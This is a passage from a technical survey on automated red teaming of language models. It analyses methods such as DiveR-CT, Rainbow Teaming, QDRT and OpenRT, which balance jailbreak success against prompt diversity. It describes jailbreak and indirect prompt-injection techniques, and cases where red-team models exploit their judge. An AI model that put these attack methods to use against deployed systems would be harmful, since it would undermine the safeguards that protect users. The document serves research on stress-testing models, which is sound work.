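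EIPO had a 65% probability of beating the agent trained on the task reward alone. Chen and colleagues then searched for the best fixed weight in each of a few representative games. EIPO still did better, so they infer that the weight needs to change during training. In most games α rose over time, so the agent explored first and concentrated on the task later. DiveR-CT reverses this order, concentrating on attack success first and diversity later.

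However, a multiplier has its own settings, including a starting value and a learning rate. When Chen and colleagues kept these settings for EIPO but switched to another novelty reward, the gains were less consistent. They couldn't tell whether the new reward was worse or the settings didn't suit it.

### Results that no weight selects

A threshold can also select a model that no weighted sum would choose. Suppose a tester has three red-team models and applies the weight w to the attack success rate (ASR).

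| Model | ASR | Diversity | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 1.0 | Total at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| Broad | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

All three are on the Pareto frontier, but Middle never has the highest total. It beats Broad only if w is above 1.1:

0.35 + 0.6w > 0.90 + 0.1w, so w > 1.1

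It beats Narrow only if w is below about 0.83:

0.35 + 0.6w > 0.10 + 0.9w, so w < 0.83

No weight meets both conditions. On a plot of the three models, the frontier bends inward at Middle, which lies below the straight line from Narrow to Broad. A weighted sum can select only points on or above that line.

A tester who instead requires an ASR of at least 0.6 rules out Broad and picks Middle, which is more diverse than Narrow. Under EIPO's rule, with ASR as the task reward, the minimum would be 0.9 and the tester would pick Narrow.

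The weight doesn't have to change for the tester to reach Middle, as long as success above the minimum stops counting. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a penalty of this kind to limit harmful answers from chat models, with a fixed weight and no penalty while the average harm is within the limit. The equivalent for red teaming would be:

diversity − w · max(0.6 − ASR, 0)

At w = 2, Narrow scores 0.10, Middle 0.35 and Broad −0.10. Middle wins at any weight above 1.1.

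### Filling the dent by mixing models

The tester can also mix prompts from two models. Taking 62.5% from Narrow and 37.5% from Broad gives an ASR of 0.6, the same as Middle's. If diversity also averaged in proportion, the mixture's diversity would be 0.40, higher than Middle's 0.35. The mixture would then lie on the straight line between Narrow and Broad, and the dent would disappear.

Optimisation theory measures such dents with the duality gap. For a minimum ASR of 0.6, take any multiplier λ and find the model with the highest value of:

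diversity + λ · (ASR − 0.6)

This value is never below the best diversity that the constraint allows, and it is lowest at λ = 1, where Narrow and Broad both give 0.40. Without mixing, the best allowed diversity is Middle's 0.35, which leaves a gap of 0.05 below that minimum. Mixing raises the best allowed diversity to 0.40 and closes the gap.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero for a broad class of problems. They assume that:

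- every reward is bounded and depends only on the current state and action;
- the next state also depends only on the current state and action;
- at least one policy exceeds every threshold with room to spare.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the policy is the red-team model. Under these assumptions, for any point on the straight line between two policies' average rewards, some policy achieves those rewards. The frontier therefore has no dents, and weights and thresholds trace the same frontier. Paternain and colleagues add that a weight and its matching threshold are not simply related, and that a threshold is often much easier to specify.

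A single language model can act as a mixture of models by generating each one's prompts in the right proportions. The theorem doesn't cover the KL penalty and entropy bonus, because they depend on the model's own probabilities. They still cause no dents in the trade-off curve, because a mixture does at least as well on them as the average of the models in it.

Real models can't represent every possible policy. Paternain and colleagues show that this leaves a gap of at most a constant times the approximation error. In a small navigation task where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge, the gap grew as they made the policy coarser.

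The gap can also return when the agent knows the environment's probabilities only within a range and must plan for the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example of this in which the gap is above zero but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

### Why a zero gap doesn't make a weight sufficient

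At λ = 1, Narrow, Broad and every mixture of them have the same total, so even the correct weight doesn't favour the mixture that meets the threshold. A slightly higher weight favours Narrow alone, and a slightly lower one favours Broad alone. A nearly straight frontier could explain CRT's steep fall in ASR between weights of 0.4 and 0.3, but three weights are too few to establish the frontier's shape.

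Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show the same problem with an agent that moves between three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of the two outer places and as much of the remaining time as possible in the centre. From the centre it must move to an outer place, where it can then stay or return to the centre. Choosing at random between the two moves available in each place solves the task.

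The agent earns 1 for each step in the centre and a weight for each step in an outer place. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the centre as often as it can, which is half the time. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy stays in that outer place forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same. A policy that meets the requirements is therefore never the only best policy, whatever the weights, although the duality gap is zero.

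Lagrangian training handles this by making the agent switch between places. Each multiplier accumulates the agent's shortfall from its threshold, so while the agent stays in one place, the multiplier for the other rises until the agent moves. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the agent's behaviour over the whole run meets the thresholds and comes close to the best possible reward. They assume that the agent uses a best policy for the current multipliers at each stage, which real training only approximates. Any single policy from the run may be far from a solution.

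This would explain the oscillations in DiveR-CT, and Zhao and colleagues cite the work when they describe those oscillations. One remedy is to average the policies from every stage of training, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* both describe this as impractical for large models. In red teaming, a tester who keeps every prompt doesn't need a separate averaging step, because the collection is already a mixture of what the model wrote at each stage.

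### How diversity changes the argument

The argument for mixing assumed that diversity averages in proportion, as ASR does. Pairwise measures such as mean cosine distance don't, because a mixture also contains pairs with one prompt from each model. If a share p of the prompts comes from Narrow, the mixture's diversity is:

p² · D_N + (1 − p)² · D_B + 2p(1 − p) · D_NB

D_N and D_B are the mean distances within Narrow's and Broad's prompts, and D_NB is the mean distance between a Narrow prompt and a Broad prompt. With p = 0.625 and D_NB = 0.8, the result is 0.54 instead of 0.40.

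A mixture's mean cosine distance is never lower than the average of its sources' distances, weighted by their shares of the prompts. Where it is higher, the frontier curves outwards and a weight can select a specific mixture. In the example, a weight of about 1.19 on ASR selects the mixture with 62.5% of its prompts from Narrow.

The result changes if diversity is measured only over successful prompts, as in the published comparisons. Suppose the same three distances apply to successful prompts. Narrow succeeds nine times as often as Broad, so it supplies about 94% of the mixture's successes. The mixture's diversity is then only 0.19, well below Middle's 0.35. A threshold could therefore select Middle, which neither a weight nor a mixture of Narrow and Broad can match. However, neither CRT nor DiveR-CT maximises this measure directly, because both also reward novelty in failed prompts.

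The novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also break the assumption in Paternain and colleagues' theorem that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Under these rewards, which depend on earlier prompts, the same prompt can get a high reward at step 100 and a low one at step 200. Treating the collection of earlier prompts as part of the state would formally restore the assumption, but the collection grows at every step, so no state would recur, and the red-team model doesn't see the collection when it writes.

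The other assumptions are easier to meet, since the rewards are bounded and some model can exceed the threshold unless the target is too hard. Still, there is no proof that weights and thresholds give the same frontier when rewards depend on the 16 nearest neighbours or on Self-BLEU. Zhao and colleagues' experiments can't settle this either, because when DiveR-CT beats CRT at the same ASR, it may have reached a point that no weight selects, or one that a fixed weight could select but training failed to find.

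### Does a threshold treat all successful prompts equally?

The constraint in Zhao and colleagues' method applies to the average score, so an attack that scores 0.96 earns more reward than one that scores 0.83, although they say the method treats the two equally. The difference is 0.13 times the multiplier λ_R, so it is 0.13 when λ_R is 1 and 1.3 when λ_R is at its cap of 10.

The difference disappears only if the multiplier is zero. DiveR-CT scales its multiplier by a positive number at each update, so the multiplier can get very small but never reaches zero.

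A high score is also useful because it makes up for failures. With a threshold of 0.7 on the average score, a failed prompt that scores 0.18 leaves a shortfall of 0.52. Making that up takes two prompts that score 0.96, or four that score 0.83.

The pass/fail constraint on ASR from the previous section would treat successes equally. The table gives the reward for success under each constraint, with a multiplier of 2 and a cut-off of 0.5:

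| Judge's score | Constraint on average score | Constraint on ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 1.92 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.66 | 2 |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

The drawback of a per-prompt threshold is that a prompt scoring just below it gets no reward. DiveR-CT constrains the average score instead, so there is no need to raise the average further once it reaches the threshold, but this is a weaker property than treating each successful prompt equally.

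Pass/fail scoring would also make EIPO's rule more useful for red teaming. The rule requires a model to match the highest achievable average score, so with raw scores the model can't replace a prompt that scores 0.96 with one that scores 0.83. Pass/fail scoring would let it use any prompt that reliably succeeds.

Safe RLHF trains a chat model to be helpful while keeping its average harm below a limit, but the average can stay below that limit even when a few answers are very harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors with stricter constraints. HC-RLHF requires the model to meet its safety limit with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm. A red-teaming method could likewise constrain the distribution of unsafe scores, for instance to ensure that some successes are mild and others severe.

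### Thresholds and over-optimisation

Another argument for a threshold is that the highest scores may be the least trustworthy. The judge in red teaming is an imperfect measure of quality, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) found that when training pushes too hard on such a measure, the score can keep rising while true quality falls.

Zhao and colleagues tested for this by scoring the attacks with a second classifier that was not used in training. Plain reinforcement learning had a much lower ASR under the second classifier. For the other methods, the ASR fell most at high success rates and rose at the lowest ones. At each of the three levels, DiveR-CT had a higher ASR than its competitors under the second classifier, though their ASRs under the first were about the same.

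Much of this pattern comes from aiming for a lower success rate, which a tester can also do with a smaller weight. The comparison at equal success rates is better evidence for the constraint, but DiveR-CT's different novelty reward could also have contributed. The second classifier is also a weak check. Judging by its name, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, it was built for Danish, but the attacks were in English.

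*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses constraints to prevent over-optimisation in chat models trained with several reward models at once, each measuring a different aspect of quality. Each reward model is useful only up to a certain score, and that limit depends partly on how strongly the reward models are correlated. The constraints keep training within these limits, with Lagrange multipliers as the weights.

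The tester must first find the limits. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements the method for a single reward model. It trained models to maximise that model's score without a KL penalty, then compared the results with a more trusted reward model. The original method uses a smooth function to keep each multiplier between −1 and 1. The reimplementation cuts off values outside that range instead, because the smooth function made the multipliers respond too slowly.

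A negative multiplier penalizes further increases in the score, so training pushes the score back down when it passes the limit. DiveR-CT's multiplier can't be negative, so when a red-team model's average score is above the threshold, only the novelty rewards can bring it down. If the model can exploit the judge while still producing novel prompts, nothing in training discourages it from doing so. To prevent that, a tester would need an upper limit on the judge's score, set at the point where people no longer agree that higher-scoring responses are worse.

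## Can a method secure diversity without weighing it against success?

Two designs require neither a weight on novelty, as a weighted sum does, nor a target for success, as a constraint does. One multiplies a prompt's success by its difference from other prompts, so a prompt must do reasonably well on both to get a high score. The other sorts attacks into categories and looks for the strongest prompt in each, so it never compares prompts of different kinds. Both designs have other settings that affect the balance between success and diversity much as a weight does.

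### Multiplying success by difference

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits red teaming into two tasks. A language model first writes a long list of varied goals, each with an example attack and a yes-or-no question for judging success. If the goal is to make the target recommend daily exercise, the question is whether the response does so. The example attacks rarely work, but they are varied and easy to produce. The red-team model then learns to write attacks that achieve these goals.

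The red-team model writes several attacks in a row for each goal. The reward for one attack is:

R = R_success × R_example × R_difference × R_length

| Factor | What raises it | Attacks it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| R_success | A response that the judge thinks achieves the goal | All |
| R_example | Similarity to the goal's example attack | The first |
| R_difference | Difference from every earlier attack for the same goal | All after the first |
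| R_length | A short attack | All |

A factor that doesn't apply to an attack is set to a constant. Rewarding similarity to the example discourages repetition because each goal has its own example, and a model that stays near all of them can't write the same attack every time.

Beutel and colleagues found that multiplying worked best because it kept the model from giving up on any one aim. Two invented prompts show the difference from adding:

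| Prompt | Success | Difference | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat that works | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Original prompt that fails | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Adding the rewards for success and diversity can favour a varied attack that fails over a less varied one that succeeds. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* added them in a run that collapsed. Multiplying them would have given failed attacks no reward, however varied, but nobody has tested whether that would have prevented the collapse.

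Multiplying the scores is still less strict than Jailbreak-R1's gate, under which a failed attack never earns more than a successful one. Judges seldom give a failed attack exactly zero, so its product can still exceed that of a successful attack. If the original prompt above scored 0.10 for success, its product would be 0.10, which is higher than the successful repeat's.

A product also has an exchange rate, but it applies to proportions. Halving success costs nothing if difference doubles, since 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4 × 0.6. Taking logarithms gives:

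ln R = ln R_success + ln R_example + ln R_difference + ln R_length

Ranking prompts by the product therefore gives the same order as an equally weighted sum of the factors' logarithms. Raising a factor to a power would change its weight in that sum.

The range of each factor also affects how much it can reduce the reward. Beutel and colleagues considered length less important than the other aims, so they scaled its factor between 0.5 and 1. Length can therefore reduce an attack's reward by at most half, whereas failure can remove nearly all of it.

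### One goal, step by step

The goals already vary the subject of the attacks, so Beutel and colleagues wanted R_difference to measure style. They find the directions in embedding space that the example attacks in a batch span, and subtract the part of each new attack's embedding that lies along them. What remains should mostly reflect style. The reward is then:

D = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to an earlier attack for the same goal)

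R_difference = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 · (D − m) / (s + 0.1)))

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of D in the batch. If s is 0.1, an attack with mean D gets 0.50, one a standard deviation above the mean gets 0.92, and one a standard deviation below gets 0.08.

Suppose the red-team model makes five attempts at the exercise goal. The numbers are invented, all the attacks are short, and factors that don't apply are set to 1.

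| Attack | What the model writes | R_success | R_example or R_difference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rewording of the example | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 2 | Almost the same attack again | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 3 | An attack in a new style | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 4 | Another new style, which fails | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 5 | A return to the first style | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

After each attack, the model is told whether the attack succeeded and asked for a different one. If R_difference was below 0.5, it is also told that the attack was too similar to earlier ones. The fifth attack differs from the fourth but still earns little reward, because the formula compares it with whichever earlier attack is most similar.

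The comparison doesn't extend to other goals, so a model could use the same five styles for every goal and earn a high difference reward each time. Each attack also earns only its own reward, so the model gets no extra reward for choosing a first attack that makes later ones easier to vary.

### Results for the product

Beutel and colleagues used a red-team model about the size of GPT-3.5 to attack GPT-4 Turbo. The red-team model made five attempts per goal in training and ten in testing. In one task, indirect prompt injection, it hid an instruction in a web page or tool output that the target would read. In the other, it tried to elicit unsafe responses.

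The tables average results over ten attempts, and each trained method had three training runs. The diversity score is based on cosine similarity and covers both successful and failed attacks. Higher scores mean more varied attacks.

| Prompt injection | ASR | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Product, trained on single attacks | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
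| Product, trained on sequences | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Product, trained on sequences, style reward | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

| Unsafe responses | ASR | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| CRT | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Product, trained on single attacks | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
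| Product, trained on sequences | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Product, trained on sequences, style reward | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

On unsafe responses, all three versions of the product beat CRT on every measure. CRT's success varied widely between runs, with an average of 0.69 and a reported spread of 0.42. Beutel and colleagues used the weights that CRT's developers had suggested, so a tuned CRT might have done better. But they also read the attacks and found CRT's fairly uniform, despite its diversity scores.

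The trade-off also appears among the versions of the product. Limiting the difference reward to style raised style diversity on both tasks and lowered the average ASR by 7 percentage points on each. The ASR for unsafe responses varied by more than that between runs, so the evidence for a drop in ASR is stronger for prompt injection.

Overall diversity on prompt injection was nearly the same for every method, including the untrained baseline. Most of it probably came from the varied goals. A designer can therefore increase diversity by writing a longer or broader list of goals, without changing the reward.

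A list of goals helps only if the red-team model pursues them, and on unsafe responses it mostly didn't. Its success reward for that task was itself a weighted sum:

R_success = 0.5 × (score on the goal's question) + 0.5 × (score from a general moderation classifier)

An attack that ignored its goal but got the highest score from the moderation classifier still earned 0.5. Multiplying the two scores, which the designers mention as an option, would have reduced that to zero. The attack success rates in the table come from the moderation classifier. Judged by the goals' questions instead, the single-attack version succeeded 15% of the time and the sequence versions 3%, compared with 1% for CRT and 0% for plain reinforcement learning. In an ablation with one run per setting, similarity to the example attack contributed much more to diversity than the goals' questions did.

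### Keeping the strongest prompt of each kind

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) does not combine success and diversity into one reward. It keeps an archive of prompts instead of training a red-team model. The archive is a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings, and each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The method builds on MAP-Elites, a 2015 evolutionary algorithm by Mouret and Clune, and belongs to a family called quality-diversity search.

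The researchers first fill the archive with simple prompts. Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a prompt from the archive at random.
2. It picks a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose prompts are weak.
3. A language model, the mutator, rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category and then its attack style.
4. A filter discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original's.
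5. The target answers the new prompt.
6. A judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The cell keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer.

The algorithm compares each new prompt only with the one already in its cell. An excellent role-play attack can't replace a weak attack in another cell that relies on misspellings, so the algorithm needs no rule for how much success to trade for a new style.

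MAP-Elites normally classifies a new candidate to decide which cell of the archive it belongs in. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and assumes that the mutator followed its instructions. This avoids classification errors and keeps the mutator from neglecting whole categories, but a prompt filed under role play may not contain any role play.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% did so from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures aren't comparable with the ASR of a trained red-team model, because the archive keeps only the best prompt found for each cell. If every attempt had a 10% chance of success and each cell received 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success in a cell would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The archive's ASR would then be about 88%, even though 90% of attempts failed.

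In a separate test, Samvelyan and colleagues compared their method, Rainbow Teaming, with PAIR, which refines prompts for one harmful request at a time. Using the same language model to write prompts, Rainbow Teaming produced 66 successful prompts covering 41 of 100 harmful behaviours, while PAIR produced 14 covering 11. Rainbow Teaming's prompts also overlapped less in wording, with a Self-BLEU of 0.51 compared with 0.74. Llama Guard judged these successes, but a stricter classifier accepted only eight of Rainbow Teaming's prompts and one of PAIR's.

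### Near copies in different cells

A grid can be filled with similar prompts. One effective trick may work for fraud, violence and self-harm with only a few words changed, and the mutator can carry it from cell to cell. The search depends on this transfer, since attack success fell when Samvelyan and colleagues allowed mutations only within a cell.

The filter in step 4 limits the copying. They tested the method with and without it:

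| | ASR | Self-BLEU | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 0.92 | 0.42 | 3.10 |
| Without the filter | 0.99 | 0.79 | 6.35 |

Lower values in the last two columns mean more variety. Removing the filter raised success by seven percentage points and nearly doubled the overlap in wording. The archive also compressed about twice as well because its prompts were more repetitive. The filter's threshold, which discarded about a quarter of the new prompts, therefore sets a balance between success and diversity that the grid does not determine.

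The filter compares a prompt only with the one it came from, so two similar prompts can still end up in different cells if they come from different originals.

Keeping the best prompt in each cell also preserves the judge's mistakes, since a prompt is hard to replace once the judge has rated its harmless answer as very unsafe. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects anecdotes about AI systems that met their objectives in unintended ways, Samvelyan recalls that the archive had filled with ineffective prompts that the judge wrongly rated as effective. In a later test of a cybersecurity version of Rainbow Teaming, an automated evaluation counted every prompt in the archives as a success, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%, depending on the target.

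### Adding a memory

Rainbow Teaming discards a cell's old prompt whenever it finds a better one. Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *Ruby Teaming*, suspected that a history of these replacements could help the mutator. Their method stores the last three successful changes to each cell, along with a language model's written critique of how well each prompt worked. The mutator receives these examples and critiques when it rewrites a prompt for that cell.

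The Ruby Teaming researchers attacked Llama 2-chat 7B with a grid of 11 risk categories and 10 attack styles. Ruby Teaming's archive reached an ASR of 74%, compared with 54% for their own version of Rainbow Teaming. They think they couldn't reproduce Rainbow Teaming's original results mainly because their mutator was a tenth the size of the original. A larger memory didn't always help. After 1,000 iterations, the ASR was 62% with two stored entries, 65% with three and 49% with four.

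They also report gains on two measures of diversity. If pᵢ is the share of all successes that fall in risk category i, the usual formulas are:

Shannon's evenness = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln 11

Simpson's diversity = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Evenness rose from 0.89 to 0.95, and Simpson's diversity rose from 0.87 to 0.90, out of a maximum of about 0.91 for 11 categories.

Both measures describe how evenly the successes are spread over the risk categories, not how much the prompts themselves differ. If all 110 cells succeeded, evenness would be exactly 1, even if every prompt used the same trick. Part of the gain in diversity may therefore come from the gain in success, and the diversity gain doesn't show that Ruby Teaming's prompts varied more in wording or style.

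### How the choice of cells sets the balance

The designer of an archive must decide which differences between attacks count. Suppose one method finds a successful role-play attack on each of ten topics, and another finds ten styles of attack on a single topic. In a grid based only on topics, the first method fills ten cells and the second fills one. A grid based only on styles reverses the result, and in a grid with both, each method fills ten cells out of 100. Beutel and colleagues list this need for hand-picked categories as a drawback of Rainbow Teaming.

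Later archives divide attacks in other ways. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) combines six attack strategies, six ways of encoding the text and seven categories of harm, which gives 252 cells. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) uses a 25-by-25 grid of 625 cells.

The number of cells affects success as well as diversity, because the attempts are divided among the cells. In the earlier example, 2,000 attempts gave each of 100 cells 20 chances, and 88 cells succeeded on average. With 1,000 cells, each gets two chances. Although each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, the ASR, measured as the share of cells with a success, falls from 88% to 19%. The number of kinds of attack found rises from 88 to 190.

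A tester also needs to know whether the ASR counts empty cells. In the Gemma study it does not, because the ASR is the share of archive entries that succeed. A method that filled ten of the 252 cells, all with successful attacks, would have an ASR of 100% but a coverage (the share of cells that hold a prompt) of only 4%.

The archive does not reward variety within a cell. If the search finds five unrelated attacks with the same topic and style, the archive keeps only the strongest, even though a developer who wanted training data might prefer all five.

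*T-MAP* (2026), an archive method for attacking AI agents, acknowledges that coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity, so it also measures how much the prompts in its final archive differ in wording and meaning, and how much the agents' actions differ. An appendix to *Manifold of Failure* likewise counts how many cells use each common word. The recurring words point to a few familiar devices, such as fictional framing and claims of authority.

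### Training models to fill the grid

Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming produce a fixed set of prompts. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, instead trained red-team models that can write new prompts for any cell on request. Their method, QDRT, combines a grid with a product. The grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, for 154 cells. At each step, a model receives a category c and a style s and earns:

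R = P(c) × P(s) × (unsafe score)

P(c) and P(s) are the probabilities that judges assign to the requested category and style. An attack that succeeds in the wrong style receives almost no reward. For example, if the unsafe score is 0.9 and P(c) is 0.8, the reward is 0.65 when P(s) is 0.9 but 0.04 when P(s) is 0.05.

QDRT trains four GPT-2 models at once and assigns each a share of the attack styles. Every 400 steps, it reassigns the styles according to which ones each model writes most often. It also stores successful prompts separately for each cell and reuses them in training, so common kinds of attack can't displace rare ones. The underlying training algorithm is a GFlowNet, which encourages some variety in a model's prompts within a cell.

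Wang and colleagues measured coverage and the QD-Score, which sums the unsafe scores of each cell's best prompt. The last column below is the QD-Score divided by the number of filled cells.

| Target | Method | QD-Score | Coverage | Score per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain reinforcement learning | 64.2 | 58% | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GFlowNet | 80.2 | 74% | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QDRT | 102.2 | 96% | 0.69 |
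| Gemma-2-9B | Plain reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 58% | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GFlowNet | 77.0 | 75% | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | QDRT | 93.9 | 98% | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain reinforcement learning | 81.2 | 68% | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GFlowNet | 101.3 | 80% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QDRT | 130.2 | 98% | 0.86 |

QDRT had the highest QD-Score and coverage against every target, ahead of Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming. Against Llama and Gemma, however, its average score per filled cell was the lowest of the three, so its higher QD-Score there came from filling more cells. The extra cells may be harder, in which case QDRT's prompts could still be as strong as the others' in the cells all three methods filled.

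The QD-Score also trades success against diversity, because two cells with scores of 0.5 add as much to it as one cell with a score of 1, even though both prompts might be borderline failures. A cell counts towards coverage even if its prompt fails.

QDRT trained on the same categories the evaluation used, which gives it an advantage over methods designed for other aims. Wang and colleagues checked part of this problem by having a different language model relabel the attack styles. QDRT's QD-Scores fell to between 91.9 and 117.4 but remained the highest for all three targets. The check kept the same list of styles and the same unsafe scores, and Wang and colleagues leave the effect of other categories to future work.

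## Where do published methods lie on the two axes?

Most papers on a new red-teaming method compare it with a few others. Several studies from 2026 score more methods, or more versions of one method, on both success and diversity. The largest, *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the developers of QDRT), provides a common codebase for 37 attack methods. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, compared ten methods, and Kwon and colleagues compared nine. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, mainly compared versions of their own method, which they claim is Pareto optimal.

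| Study | Main target | What counts as a success | Diversity measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (OpenRT) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o-mini scores the response 5 out of 5 | Mean cosine distance |
| Song and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | At least one of ten attacks on a request works | Mean cosine distance after removing the effect of the request |
| Kwon and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama Guard 3 gives five responses an average above 0.5 | Number of clusters |
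| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Guard 3 judges all five responses unsafe | Number of topics |

The first two studies use fixed lists of harmful requests, so their ASR is the share of requests for which a method finds a working attack. In the other two, the red-team model generates its own requests, and ASR is the share of its prompts that work.

### OpenRT's results against GPT-5.2

OpenRT gives every method the same requests from HarmBench. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes and revises prompts for every method that needs a helper model. The study covers 20 targets, but its diversity analysis covers only GPT-5.2. The table shows 13 of the 35 methods that Wang and colleagues tested against that model.

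| Method | Approach | ASR | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | Several agents evolve attack code | 99.0% | 0.820 |
| Mousetrap | Nests the request in layers of logic | 97.5% | 0.174 |
| X-Teaming | Several agents plan a conversation | 75.5% | 0.795 |
| JOOD | Transforms images | 65.0% | below 0.001 |
| PAIR | A language model refines one prompt | 38.5% | 0.787 |
| Crescendo | Escalates over several turns | 32.5% | 0.766 |
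| SeqAR | Genetic algorithm | 25.0% | 0.087 |
| CipherChat | Encrypts the request | 14.5% | 0.055 |
| TreeAttack | Searches a tree of prompts | 11.0% | above 0.70 |
| GPTFuzzer | Mutates existing prompts | 11.0% | 0.528 |
| AutoDAN | Genetic algorithm | 2.0% | 0.599 |
| Rainbow Teaming | Archive of risk categories and styles | 0.5% | below 0.001 |
| HADES | Alters images | 0.0% | 0.604 |

EvoSynth has the highest ASR and the highest stated diversity score. It therefore dominates every other method in the table, except possibly TreeAttack, which has no exact score. Several of the OpenRT researchers also developed EvoSynth.

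Wang and colleagues note that diversity does not always correlate with attack success, and they point to Mousetrap and TreeAttack. Across the 16 methods for which they report diversity scores, the correlation between ASR and diversity is weak, at about 0.2, with scores below 0.001 counted as zero.

The methods had unequal budgets. GPTFuzzer made 9,705 model calls and used 9.44 million tokens, while Crescendo made 1,161 calls and used 6.11 million. Simple methods such as FlipAttack, which scrambles the text, used fewer than 200,000 tokens. A simple method might succeed more often if a tester used as many tokens on repeated attempts as GPTFuzzer or Crescendo used.

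### How the score treats a reused template

OpenRT's diversity score is the mean cosine distance between successful prompts, which are written for different requests. Two prompts can therefore be far apart because one is about malware and the other about harassment, even if both use the same attack.

A simple model shows how this affects methods that use a template. Suppose each prompt's embedding is the sum of a template part and a request part, and that the request parts are at right angles to the template part and to each other. If the request part accounts for a share *a* of the embedding's squared length, every pair of prompts has similarity 1 − *a*, so the diversity score is *a*. A long template around an encrypted request would score near 0. A short template around a plainly worded request could score much higher, although both methods repeat a single trick.

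Song and colleagues measured the effect with text-embedding-3-large, the embedding model OpenRT uses. They generated prompts for 50 requests using known attack strategies. Prompts that used the same strategy on different requests were 0.60 apart on average, while prompts that used different strategies on the same request were 0.41 apart. A method that uses one strategy for every request could therefore score about 0.60 in OpenRT, which is what AutoDAN scored.

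Mousetrap's low diversity score probably reflects a repeated technique, and its results on other targets show the risk of relying on a single technique. It succeeded on every request against Mistral Large 3 and on none against Claude Haiku 4.5.

Rainbow Teaming's near-zero diversity score is harder to interpret because it may come from a single successful prompt. OpenRT's success rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 requests, so Rainbow Teaming's ASR of 0.5% probably means one success. With only one prompt, the diversity formula has no pairs to compare and divides by zero, and a program may return 0 in that case. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the score to virtually identical prompts across different requests.

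JOOD and CS-DJ, another image-based method, also scored below 0.001, but they would have had about 130 and 30 successes, respectively. The score seems to cover only an attack's text, and these methods may send nearly the same text with different images.

HADES has a diversity score of 0.604, but it never succeeded against GPT-5.2, so under the stated formula it should have no score. Either the 0.604 comes from a different run or the calculation included failed prompts. If failures counted, Rainbow Teaming would have had plenty of pairs, and its low score would indicate real repetition. A diversity score against Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct, where Rainbow Teaming had an ASR of 96.5%, would be much more informative.

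### Removing the request from the score

Song and colleagues correct for the request before measuring diversity. They use LEACE, which changes the embeddings so that no linear model can predict from them which request a prompt belongs to. They then measure the distance between prompts at each turn of the conversation.

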